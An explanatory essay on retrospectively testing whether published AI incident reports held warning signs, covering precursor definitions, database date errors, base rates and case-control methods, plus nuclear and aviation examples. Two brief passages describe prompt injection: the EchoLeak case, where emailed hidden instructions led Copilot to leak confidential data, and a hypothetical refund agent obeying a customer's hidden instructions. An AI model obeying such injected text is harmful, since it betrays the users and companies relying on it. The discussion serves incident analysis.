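# Testing whether published AI incident reports contained warning signs before documented failures

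## What precursors and AI incident reports are

An AI incident report is a document, most often a news story, court filing or official notice, about an event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly caused it. Public databases collect these reports. After a serious failure, people go back through them, find an earlier event that resembles the failure, and conclude that it was a warning. A retrospective test checks that conclusion by examining whether the information available beforehand distinguished the case that failed from cases that did not. People in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries have argued about such claims for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from those industries.

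On 14 December 2016, the day Uber launched self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of them running a red light, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Investigation* (2017). In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Both incidents involved the same company and technology, and a car that runs red lights is clearly dangerous to pedestrians. It is harder to say whether the first incident was a warning of the second, partly because the answer depends on what "warning" means.

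### Precursors, near misses and warning signs

Safety engineers start from the accident sequence, in which something departs from normal, the situation grows more hazardous step by step, and the last step is the accident. *Accident precursors, near misses, and warning signs* (Saleh, Saltmarsh and colleagues, 2013) formalizes this idea with the theory of discrete event systems, which models a machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to the next. *Near-miss management systems and observability-in-depth* (Gnoni and Saleh, 2017) restates the core definition, that a precursor is any truncation of an accident sequence. If the full sequence is e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, where eₙ is the accident, then a precursor is a run of events that starts at e₁ and stops at some eₖ, with k smaller than n. A near miss is a precursor with k close to n, so almost everything needed for the accident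 has happened. Gnoni and Saleh admit that how close k must be is partly subjective.

They use a separate term, accident pathogen, for a bad condition that lies dormant until something else triggers it. Their example is a failed emergency power system at a nuclear plant, which has no effect until the main supply also fails.

"Warning sign" is a broader term than any of these. It covers any information available before a failure that should have raised the estimated probability of that failure, whether or not the information describes an event. An engineer's worried memo can be a warning sign even if no part of an accident sequence has occurred. A near miss that nobody noticed is still a precursor, even though it warned no one.

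Some definitions of "precursor" can be applied before an accident happens, while others can in practice be applied only afterwards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats an observed event or condition as a precursor if it could lead to core damage when combined with further, hypothetical failures. Analysts can apply this definition without waiting for an accident, so they can also count precursors that no accident followed. Most people instead start from a disaster and look back for its precursors. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) mocks this habit, saying that experts and laypeople alike can identify the precursors to Challenger or Three Mile Island with "great retrovisual acuity". The word can also be used so broadly that it covers almost anything. For the workshop where Corcoran spoke, the National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) asked participants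 to limit the term to events in the accident chain, so that they could discuss how an organisation looks for precursors without counting the organisation itself as one.

Saleh and colleagues write that missed precursors may provide only tragic proof, after the fact, that an accident was preventable. Their definition does not fully support this claim, because an event may be a truncated version of the sequence that later killed someone and still have looked, at the time, exactly like many others that led to no accident.

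### Incidents and hazards

The AI Incident Database is a public archive whose editors group press reports and other documents by event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Near harm means that the system helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. The editors record near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. They use the term "issue" for a danger that isn't tied to an event, such as a theoretical attack demonstrated in a paper.

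The OECD, an intergovernmental body that runs its own monitor, defines incidents differently. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) finds that definitions across the field differ in the same way, with the EU's AI Act requiring actual harm.

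The San Francisco red-light case is therefore classified differently depending on the vocabulary. It is an incident in the AI Incident Database, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of near harm. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because nobody was hurt. In aviation it would be an incident rather than an accident. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) explains that an aviation incident substantially raises the risk of an accident, while an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2023) lists the case as a vulnerability.

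Whether the incident was also a precursor depends on which accident is meant. It was a near miss for a collision at that junction, which would have needed only cross traffic to happen. Whether it was a precursor to the Arizona death is unclear. *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights* (Morris, 2017) relays a *New York Times* report that blamed the cars' mapping programs, and a fault in recognising traffic lights might play no part in a different kind of crash. But the cars also carried human backups, and the Examiner remarked that it was unclear why no one had simply hit the brakes. A backup who does not intervene is a pathogen in Gnoni and Saleh's sense, and could contribute to many different accidents.

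### One database entry, field by field

The red light is the subject of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 8*. Its main fields are these:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Uber Autonomous Cars Running Red Lights |
| Description | One sentence: Uber vehicles with self-driving technology ran red lights during street testing in San Francisco |
| Alleged developer and deployer | Uber |
| Alleged harmed parties | Pedestrians and motorists |
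| Incident date | 15 August 2014 |
| Reports | Nine: three from 2016, six from 2017 |
| Editor | Sean McGregor |
| Classifications | Three schemes, one of them filled in by machine |
| Variants (same system, causes and harms) | None |
| Similar incidents, by text | A Waymo collision with a bus; a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes; the Arizona death |

Several of these fields are misleading if read literally. For example, the database lists both parties who were harmed and parties who were nearly harmed under "Harmed", so the entry wrongly suggests that the cars hit someone.

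The number of reports on an incident measures press attention, and McGregor describes it as a proxy for interest in the incident. The nine reports here provide far fewer than nine independent observations. At least three of the 2017 reports retell the same *New York Times* investigation, another is a list of ten alarming AI stories, and one from 2016, headlined "Uber Denounces Traffic Light Laws After Self-Driving Car Runs Red Light", reads as satire.

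The classifications differ on what went wrong. Under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the entry is labeled "specification" (the system did not do what its designers intended) and "assurance" (people could not adequately monitor or control it), but not "robustness". The machine-assigned label, from a taxonomy developed at MIT, is "lack of capability or robustness". A researcher looking for earlier robustness failures would therefore find the red light under the MIT taxonomy but miss it under the Georgetown scheme. The MIT label also places the event after deployment, while AVID assigns it to model development and evaluation.

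Software compiles the list of similar incidents by comparing texts, so a match is only weak evidence that two incidents share a cause. The list does connect the red light to the death, which is the kind of link a retrospective test needs. But for the death of a teenage ChatGPT user, the same method returns a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall and a computer program that fired an employee.

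### Which date a test should use

The most serious error is in the date field, which reads 15 August 2014, 28 months before the event. None of the nine reports is older than 2016, and *Uber "self-driving" cars run red lights on Day 1*, a mailing-list post by the safety specialist Ladkin (2016), links to a Guardian story of 14 December 2016. Paeth and colleagues cite the entry with the year 2014, so the error now appears in the literature. It would distort any calculation of lead time, the time between the first usable warning sign and the failure. The red light preceded the Arizona death by 15 months, but the date field makes it 43. The AI Incident Database also shows reporting lag, the gap between each incident date and its first published report. With its current date, Incident 8 would show a lag of more than two years, although newspapers reported it the same day.

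A correct entry can mislead too, because the date field does not always hold the same kind of date. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to use the date of the harmful event. Failing that, they accept, in order, the date of the first harm in an ongoing episode; the earliest event in a series; a lawsuit, recall or investigation; the first public report; and finally the source's publication.

Even an accurate incident date doesn't show when outsiders could have known about the incident. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025) is dated 11 April 2025, the day Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died by suicide. His parents sued OpenAI 137 days later, on 26 August, and the case was added to the database the same day. The editors link it to the death of another ChatGPT user, in Texas, in July 2025. Neither the lawsuit nor the database entry existed when the Texas user died, although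 sorting by incident date puts the Raine case first and makes it look like a warning.

The OECD's monitor instead builds its entries from news coverage. It lists the Raine case under 27 August 2025, as *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide*, apparently again under 25 November 2025, as *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California*, and once more under 20 April 2026, as *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California*. A count of entries would therefore include one death three times. The likely reason, given in the OECD's account of its method, is that the monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and later ones are likely to end up as a separate event.

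The Uber case also has a date on which the cause became public. In December 2016 Uber blamed human error and suspended the person monitoring the car. The *New York Times* published a contrary account, based on internal documents and two anonymous employees, on 24 February 2017. Someone collecting warnings in January would have found Uber's explanation that human error was to blame. Nobody could have found the event in the AI Incident Database before the Arizona crash, because the database did not open to the public until November 2020.

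Which date to use depends on whose knowledge matters. The event date shows the order in which incidents happened. The date of the first press report is the earliest that regulators, competitors and the public could have learned of an incident from the news, and the date of entry is the earliest that a database user could have found it there. The people running the system may have known earlier.

### Why people expect precursors

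The belief that small events are warning signs of large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From accident records, he estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers have drawn these numbers as a triangle ever since. They have also taken the triangle to mean that the same unsafe conditions cause accidents at all three levels, so preventing the minor accidents at the bottom would also prevent the deaths at the top. Near-miss reporting rests on a weaker form of this idea. Gnoni and Saleh argue that near misses and accidents share some or many of their causes, and that learning from a near miss costs less than learning from an accident.

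Critics have attacked both the numbers and the inference. In a 2011 review of Heinrich's work, the safety engineer Fred Manuele reported that the underlying records were no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. The stronger objection is that workers cut their hands and slip on stairs for reasons that have little to do with why a chemical plant explodes. BP's injury rates had improved before the 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery. The independent panel that examined BP's American refineries concluded that the company had wrongly taken this improvement as a sign that its processes were safe.

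Gnoni and Saleh list Texas City among the accidents in which investigators found repeated precursors, so it is not evidence against precursors in general. Slips and cuts were the wrong events to watch. Heinrich applied his ratio only to accidents of the same kind, while others used it more broadly. With his restriction, the triangle comes close to the formal definition, under which an earlier event bears on a later accident if both belong to the same sequence or share a dormant fault. Even then, the ratio is a poor basis for a forecast. Taken literally, it means that one accident in 330, or about 0.3%, causes a major injury.

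### Three separate questions

"The signs were there" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

Whether a warning sign existed depends on what was true before the failure, though later knowledge may help answer the question. For example, investigators can establish years afterwards that a car drove itself through a red light, and whether the fault behind it contributed to a later crash.

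Whether those responsible could have known of a precursor depends on what information had reached them, so the answer differs from person to person. Uber had documents on six missed traffic lights, while a member of the public who relied on the company's statements had only its explanation of human error until late February 2017.

A warning sign can be real and known but still too weak to justify action at the time, because acting has drawbacks and most alarming events don't lead to serious harm. In San Francisco, the mayor asked Uber's chief executive to take the cars off the streets, citing safety, and within about a week California's Department of Motor Vehicles had revoked their registrations in a dispute over permits. Whether running red lights was enough on its own to justify stopping the company's testing everywhere depends on how many other test cars ran red lights and never killed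 anyone, which can't be determined from a record of one event.

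## How to test whether earlier reports gave warning

Testing whether earlier incident reports gave warning is like evaluating a diagnostic test, with an earlier report in place of the positive result and a later failure in place of the disease. Doctors can't judge a diagnostic test only by how many sick people test positive, because a test that came out positive for everybody would score perfectly. They also need to know how many healthy people test positive and how common the disease is.

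In an invented example, 10,000 companies use an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions) to handle customer complaints, and the agents can issue refunds without human approval. In one year, the agents at 20 of these companies each pay out more than $1 million in mistaken refunds. People then notice that most of the 20 had already been in the news for smaller mistakes of the same kind, and say that there were warning signs.

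### Writing the rules before the search

The first step is to define the failure and the systems that could have suffered it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for tracking trends that also suits this purpose. The template is called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For the refunds, the question would be how many of the companies whose AI agent can issue refunds without approval lost more than $1 million to mistaken refunds in the calendar year. The "opportunity" part matters because it determines which companies count as not having failed. A company whose agent only answers questions can't lose money this way, and probably has no reports of mistaken refunds either. Including thousands of such companies would make the warning sign look rarer among non-failures than it really is.

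A definition can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a question limited to teenagers who died by suicide with a language model's help. It would fully match few incidents but partially match many, such as those involving adults or attempted suicides. They suggest revising a question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. In a retrospective test, the investigator has to make this revision before learning which cases had earlier reports. Otherwise, they may be tempted to redraw the definition to fit the failures that had them.

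The investigator next sets a cut-off date, which in the refund example is 31 December for every company. The investigator uses only reports that had appeared by then and counts only failures in the following year. To test what the public could have known, the investigator goes by publication dates, which can be much later than the events. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 75 self-driving-car incidents from the AI Incident Database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days. A few very long delays can raise a mean like this, as can errors such as the wrong date on the Uber red-light entry.

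The investigator then writes down what counts as a warning sign. In this example, the sign is a published report that the company's agent had issued at least one mistaken refund, of any amount. A broader rule might also count any complaint about the agent, or a mistaken refund by another company's agent built on the same model. Broader rules catch more of the failures, but they also flag more companies that had no failure. An investigator who chooses the rule after reading about the 20 failures can nearly always find one under which earlier reports seem to have given warning.

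### Searching and coding in the same way for everyone

Journalists and lawyers look for a company's earlier mistakes after it has lost a million dollars, but they rarely do this for companies that lost nothing. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they compare patients with healthy people. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* advises them to draw both groups from the same population and collect information in the same way, rather than, for example, asking relatives about one group and questioning the other directly.

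For incident reports, one remedy is to have software run the same search for every company. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained models to rank incidents in the AI Incident Database by how closely their text resembles a new report, to help editors file each report under the right incident. Their data held 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. An investigator could use a similar ranking to collect candidate reports on all 10,000 companies. Using full descriptions as well as titles improved the ranking measures by 15 to 25 percentage points on average, so searching headlines alone would probably miss a lot. The software must not be trained on anything published after the cut-off date, and the investigator would still have to check whether each match was a warning.

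People who don't know which companies failed should then decide whether each report meets the written rule, because knowing the outcome can change their judgement. Removing company names from the reports helps keep the outcome hidden. At least two people should code the same reports independently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers independently coded 10 incidents.

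Raw agreement between raters can overstate their reliability, because they would agree on some reports by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 90% of the reports, and each sees the warning sign in 10%. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

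### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the raters find an earlier report for 16 of the 20 companies that failed, and for 998 of the 9,980 that did not.

| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report | 16 | 998 | 1,014 |
| No earlier report | 4 | 8,982 | 8,986 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 998/9,980, or 10%. Dividing the sensitivity by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio of 8. An earlier report was eight times as common among companies that failed as among companies that didn't, so it is evidence of danger.

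The predictive value, however, is about 1.6%: of the 1,014 companies with a report, 16 had such a failure. Someone could therefore truthfully report either that four out of five failures had a public warning or that such warnings are almost never followed by a failure.

Both statements are true because failure is so rare. The base rate is 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%, which is odds of 1 to 499. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio of 8 gives 8 to 499, so the probability of failure given a report is 8/(8 + 499), or 1.6%. The likelihood ratio would have to be 499 for a report to mean that failure was as likely as not. With sensitivity still at 80%, that would require that only 16 of the 9,980 companies that did not fail had a report.

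The investigator has to calculate lead time separately for each of the 16 failures that had a report. A story published on 20 December is little help to a company that needs two months to fix its agent if the agent fails on 10 January. If only 12 of the 20 failures had a report at least two months earlier, the sensitivity for this company is 60%. The investigator has to apply the same two-month gap to the controls before comparing them with that figure. A long lead time alone doesn't make a statement useful as a warning, since "the company uses an AI agent" is true before every one of these failures, often for years.

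### Checking a sample of controls

Searching the news for 10,000 companies takes a lot of work. A case-control study, as epidemiologists call it, takes less work because it covers only all 20 failures and a random sample of companies that didn't fail, called controls. With 20 controls, about two will have an earlier report, since the false-positive rate is 10%.

The odds ratio compares the odds of having had a report in the two groups. It is 36 in both the full table, (16 × 8,982) / (4 × 998), and the sample, (16 × 18) / (4 × 2). *Measures for concordance and discordance with applications in disease control and prevention* shows that sampling leaves the odds ratio unchanged because it depends only on sensitivity and specificity (the share of controls without the sign). Here the odds ratio is (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.1).

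The investigator cannot estimate a report's predictive value directly from this sample. Of the 18 companies in it that have a report, 16 failed, so a report appears to be right 89% of the time. But that figure depends on the choice of 20 controls. With 200 controls it would be 44%, and with 2,000 it would be 7%. *Case-Control Studies*, a teaching paper, explains that nobody can estimate risks directly from such a sample, because the result depends on how many cases and controls the researcher chose.

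To recover the true predictive value, the investigator needs a base rate from another source. *Decision curve analysis revisited* makes the same correction for medical predictions, typically using a prevalence from earlier literature. For the refunds, multiplying the odds of 1 to 499 by 8 gives 1.6% again.

The base rate for AI systems is often unknown. Abraham and colleagues point out that incident databases can't be used to measure risk without data on how widely people use the systems and how often incidents get reported. They chose self-driving cars for a case study because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions, and keeps records of the miles driven. Where no similar records exist, an investigator can at best give a range. If the base rate of refund failures could be anything from 0.02% to 2%, the predictive value could be anything from 0.16%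 to 14%. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate at all when experts' plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100.

Small samples also make the odds ratio imprecise. With 20 controls, there is a 12% chance that none has a report, which makes the odds ratio infinite. If exactly two do, the odds ratio is 36, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 6 to 220. Using 200 controls narrows the interval to between 11 and 118. Adding more controls improves precision very little, because there are still only 20 failures.

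*Collapsibility in case-control studies* lists three ways to draw controls: from those who had not become cases by the end of the period, from the whole population at the start, or from those at risk as time passes. The choice determines whether the calculation estimates an odds ratio, a risk ratio or a rate ratio. These ratios hardly differ when failures are rare (in the refund example, the odds ratio is 36 and the risk ratio is 35.4). But when failures happen on scattered dates, sampling over time is more practical, because for each failure the investigator can pick a system that was running that day and hadn't failed, and give both systems the same cut-off date.

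### When the sign only measures size

A large company's agent issues more refunds than a small company's, so it has more chances to make both small mistakes and expensive ones. Journalists also pay more attention to large companies. This alone could produce every number in the refund example. Suppose that 1,250 of the companies are large:

| | Companies | Failures | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
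| Large, with earlier report | 1,000 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Large, without | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| Small, with earlier report | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Small, without | 8,736 | 0 | 0% |

These rows add up to the earlier table, so the overall likelihood ratio is still 8. But among large companies, those with a news report failed no more often than those without, so the reports added no information beyond company size. Flagging all 1,250 large companies would have caught all 20 failures, with the same predictive value as flagging companies with reports.

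An investigator can guard against this by choosing controls of similar size or by comparing failures per million refunds. If the data don't allow either, the E-value indicates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away the risk ratio entirely. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), the factor would have to make both the sign and the failure at least RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) times as likely, where RR is the risk ratio. This is 3.4 for a risk ratio of 2 and about 70 for the refund example's 35.4. Even 70 is not a safe margin, because deployments can differ in size by far more than that. In the table above, reports are 500 times as common among large companies, which also have all the failures.

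### Searching until something turns up

The calculations so far concern one sign, which the investigator chose in advance. After a disaster, people usually go through everything they can find about a single system, including complaints, bug reports, resignations, old news stories and worried emails. Suppose they would accept any of 20 kinds of sign, which are independent and each present by chance in 10% of cases. The probability of finding none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. So they would find two signs on average, and at least one about 88% of the time, even if none of the signs had anything to do with failure.

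Studying more failures does not help if the investigator accepts a different sign for each. About 88% of failures would appear to have had a warning, but so would about 88% of controls, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. The chance of a coincidental find in any one case would fall to 10% only if each of the 20 signs were present by chance in about 0.5% of cases.

Real signs are correlated. A badly run company may have complaints, resignations and bugs all at once, and this clustering makes the figure lower than 88%. But people who search a company's history after a disaster usually consider far more than 20 possibilities, and rarely write down the ones that led nowhere. If nobody specified the sign beforehand, an investigator can still choose it using half of the failures and test it on the other half, provided there are enough failures to divide. After only one failure, the proposed sign remains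 a hypothesis until someone tests it on other systems.

### Finding the causes of one incident

Most incident analysis aims instead to explain why a particular failure happened. A fault tree, a standard engineering tool for this, starts from the failure and works backwards through the conditions that could produce it, joining them with "and" where all are necessary and "or" where any one is enough.

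The top of a fault tree for a collision after a self-driving car runs a red light might require that the car enters the junction on red, the human backup doesn't brake, and another vehicle is crossing. The car could enter on red because the map is wrong or because the software fails to recognise the light. Engineers then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the failure. This tree has two. Both include crossing traffic and a backup who doesn't brake, but one adds a wrong map and the other adds a recognition fault.

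People usually use fault trees to work out what could go wrong. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) combines them with Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation, so that the trees can also help explain why something did go wrong. In a four-week project, *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents* (2024), Mylius used language models to infer possible causes from AI incident reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe this work as a demonstration of fault-tree analysis. Mylius hoped that the method could combine causes from many past incidents, provided that people kept its shortcomings in mind.

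*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes dividing the causes of agent incidents into three types. System factors include training data and the developer's standing instructions. Contextual factors include the tools available and the text that the agent reads. Cognitive errors are observable mistakes in taking in information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. A mistaken refund might have one cause of each type: training that favoured responses that please customers, hidden instructions in a customer's email, and the agent mistaking those instructions for the company's.

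Ezell and colleagues say their framework generates hypotheses, and they list the records needed to check them. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by emailing hidden instructions. They couldn't tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to separate these instructions from the user's own requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need activity logs, records of the model's reasoning and documentation of Copilot's defences. Press reports seldom include any of this, so the causes a language model infers from them are mostly educated guesses.

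Even with better records, a causal analysis of incidents would not test warning signs, because that test also requires data on systems that had no incidents. Investigators might use logs to prove that a hidden instruction caused one company's agent to issue a ruinous refund, but they still wouldn't know how many other agents had read similar instructions without serious loss. If Mylius's method found inadequate testing behind 70% of AI incidents, one would still need to know how many systems without incidents had also been inadequately tested. A real cause can predict almost nothing, as oxygen does for house fires, because it is also present where no failure occurs. A factor such as company size can also predict failure without being the fault that needs fixing.

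Causal analysis is still a good way to choose what to test. A sign drawn from a plausible account of how the system fails is more promising than one noticed in old news stories. But investigators can bring their own assumptions to the analysis. Ebert et al. (2023), in *Learning from safety science*, write about cybersecurity that "what you look for is what you find", since someone searching for a technical root cause will probably arrive at a technical fix. Controls offer some protection, because the investigators' preferred explanation must then be less common in cases where nothing went wrong.

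### The objection from system safety

Some safety researchers think it is a mistake to look for precursors at all. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) set out the view of system safety, a discipline that studies accidents in organisations and machines together. On this view, accidents come from combinations of contributing factors and shouldn't be explained by a chain of precursors. They can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

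One example is a healthcare model that helped decide which high-risk patients received extra care. Its developers used past healthcare costs to represent how ill each patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The harm came from using a model of costs to decide who needed care in a country where access to care is unequal. The model could have caused this harm without malfunctioning, so a search for earlier malfunctions might have found nothing.

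This is a good argument against treating a single earlier event as the sign, but a weaker one against testing itself, because an investigator can define a combination of conditions in advance and look for it in failures and controls. Suppose three conditions are each present in 18 of 20 failures and in 30% of controls, so each has a likelihood ratio of only 3. If 14 of the failures had all three, and the conditions are independent among controls, the combination has a sensitivity of 70%, a false-positive rate of 2.7%, and a likelihood ratio of about 26. With the base rate from the refund example, its predictive value would be about 5%, three times that of the news reports.

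Searching freely for combinations of signs is even more likely to mislead than searching for single signs. Twenty candidate signs can form 1,140 groups of three. If each sign is present by chance in 10% of cases, 32% of cases will contain all three signs from at least one group. The investigator therefore has to write down the combination beforehand, as with a single sign.

Kroll and colleagues also argue that, in many famous disasters, people knew of the hazards beforehand but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They list the conditions responsible, including constant rush, weak internal controls, short-term financial thinking and cultures in which nobody wants to hear bad news. Their evidence comes mostly from disasters, so it can't show how often the same conditions exist in organisations that never have one. They write that these conditions are widespread in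 information technology. If so, treating them as warning signs must produce a high false-positive rate. Rush and weak controls may well cause accidents, and reducing them may be worthwhile everywhere, but their presence would do little to identify which company was about to fail.

The objection still holds where the important conditions leave no written trace, or where nobody could have described the dangerous combination before it occurred. For example, news reports about a chatbot's mistakes seldom mention that its developers were under pressure to launch. The rarity of failures also makes combinations hard to test. Three conditions, each present or absent, give eight possible combinations, so 20 failures provide an average of only two or three for each.

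### How strong a sign has to be

Whether a predictive value of 1.6% justified a precaution depends on what the precaution would have cost and how much loss it could have prevented. If a precaution costs C and prevents a share e of failures, each of which causes a loss L, it lowers expected costs when the probability of failure is above C/(e × L).

Suppose a refund failure costs $5 million on average, and an inspection costs $10,000 and prevents half of the failures. Inspecting a company is then worthwhile if its probability of failure is above 0.4%. The base rate of 0.2% is too low to justify inspecting every company, but the 1.6% probability for companies with an earlier report is high enough to justify inspecting those. Inspecting all 1,014 of them would cost about $10 million and prevent about eight failures, avoiding $40 million in losses. Shutting down the agent for the year would prevent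 every failure, but if that costs $1 million per company, it is worthwhile only above a probability of 20%. Doing so at all 1,014 companies would cost about $1 billion and avoid $80 million in losses.

The same report could justify an inspection but not a shutdown. If a failure cost $100 million, the threshold for a shutdown would fall to 1%, and the report would justify one. People who say after a disaster that a company ignored the signs should specify what it should have done, because a sign too weak to justify a shutdown may still have justified a phone call.

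These calculations assume every alarm costs the same, which becomes less realistic as alarms multiply. Sidhu and colleagues note that people must triage and validate the alerts from automated monitoring of AI systems, and that balancing sensitivity against this burden may become harder as the systems grow. If inspectors grow careless after hundreds of false alarms, e falls and the threshold rises. The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company that pays for inspections while its customers bear most of the harm from a failure has a reason to set a higher threshold than a regulator would.

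## Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX

A news story about one mistaken refund is a weak warning, since most companies with such a story never suffer a serious loss. An earlier event that followed most of the same steps as the later accident should be a much stronger warning. Events like that came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and before both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. At Three Mile Island, the warning never reached the people who needed it. After the first 737 MAX crash, the regulator understood the fault and estimated how many more crashes it could cause, but let the aircraft keep flying.

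### The same valve, eighteen months apart

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, both had Babcock & Wilcox reactors. In these reactors, water kept under enough pressure to prevent boiling carries heat away from the core. A relief valve on top of a tank called the pressurizer opens when the pressure rises too far and should close once it drops. If the valve sticks open, the reactor steadily loses cooling water.

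This happened at Davis-Besse in September 1977. The pressure fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into it. Operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake on 28 March 1979.

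| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Pressurizer level | Rose as pressure fell | Rose as pressure fell |
| Operators' response | Cut back emergency cooling | Cut back emergency cooling |
| Reactor power beforehand | 9% | Nearly full |
| Time until operators stopped the leak | About 20 minutes | More than 2 hours |
| Result | No serious consequences | Severe core damage |

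President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny. It found that a control room light had misled the operators, because it showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators were also used to keeping the pressurizer from filling completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was above the water for long periods, and the metal casing failed around an estimated 90% of the fuel rods. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency pumps alone.

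Davis-Besse fits the formal definition of a precursor unusually well. Its operators closed a backup valve before the sequence went further, and the reactor had been running at 9% power, so its fuel gave off much less heat after shutdown than it would have after running at full power.

### Where the warnings stopped

Babcock & Wilcox and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated the Davis-Besse event. In November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote to colleagues suggesting clearer instructions on when operators could cut back emergency cooling. The one colleague who replied defended the Davis-Besse operators, saying they had acted as their training required.

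In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, warned in a memo that damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable" if Davis-Besse had been at full power. The company began preparing new instructions, but another manager, Donald Hallman, worried that they might lead operators to fill the whole system with water, which could cause different damage. In August he asked a third manager, Bruce Karrasch, to settle the question. The President's Commission later wrote that Dunn's warning "fell between the cracks", and plants had still received no new instructions when the accident happened in March 1979.

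An NRC official also pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error, but the NRC did not notify the utilities that ran the plants. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public utility, analysed how the pressurizer level could rise while the pressure fell. His work reached Babcock & Wilcox, the NRC and the NRC's committee of outside safety advisers, but again nobody notified the plants. At Three Mile Island, an operator complained to his superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility changed nothing. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

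The commission concluded that Dunn's warning could have prevented the accident if anyone had acted on it. This conclusion is more convincing than most such claims because Dunn had identified the specific mistake that later destroyed the core and proposed an instruction against it. But the commission did not count the equally alarming memos about accidents that never happened, so the predictive value of a memo like Dunn's is unknown.

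In this case, even a low predictive value would have justified the precaution, because it was cheap. Suppose resolving Hallman's question and writing to every plant would have cost $100,000 and prevented half of such accidents. The commission put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more. On these figures, the letter would have been worthwhile if the chance of an accident was above 1 in 5,000.

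Babcock & Wilcox also had more than one event to learn from. Relief valves had stuck open at its plants nine times before the accident, and the company had not informed its customers. Nine failures without core damage may have seemed reassuring. People can come to treat repeated anomalies as normal, as NASA did with the space shuttles. But nine failures are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each stuck valve had carried a 28% chance of core damage, the chance of no core damage in all nine would still have been 5%.

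The overall accident statistics also contained a warning. The Reactor Safety Study, a 1974 government study, had found that small leaks of this size were much more likely than the large pipe breaks the NRC concentrated on, and could be just as harmful. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The commission concluded from the study's probabilities that such an accident should have been expected within that time. Davis-Besse was a more useful warning because it also showed the exact mistake that trained operators were likely to make.

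### Reading the reports of every plant

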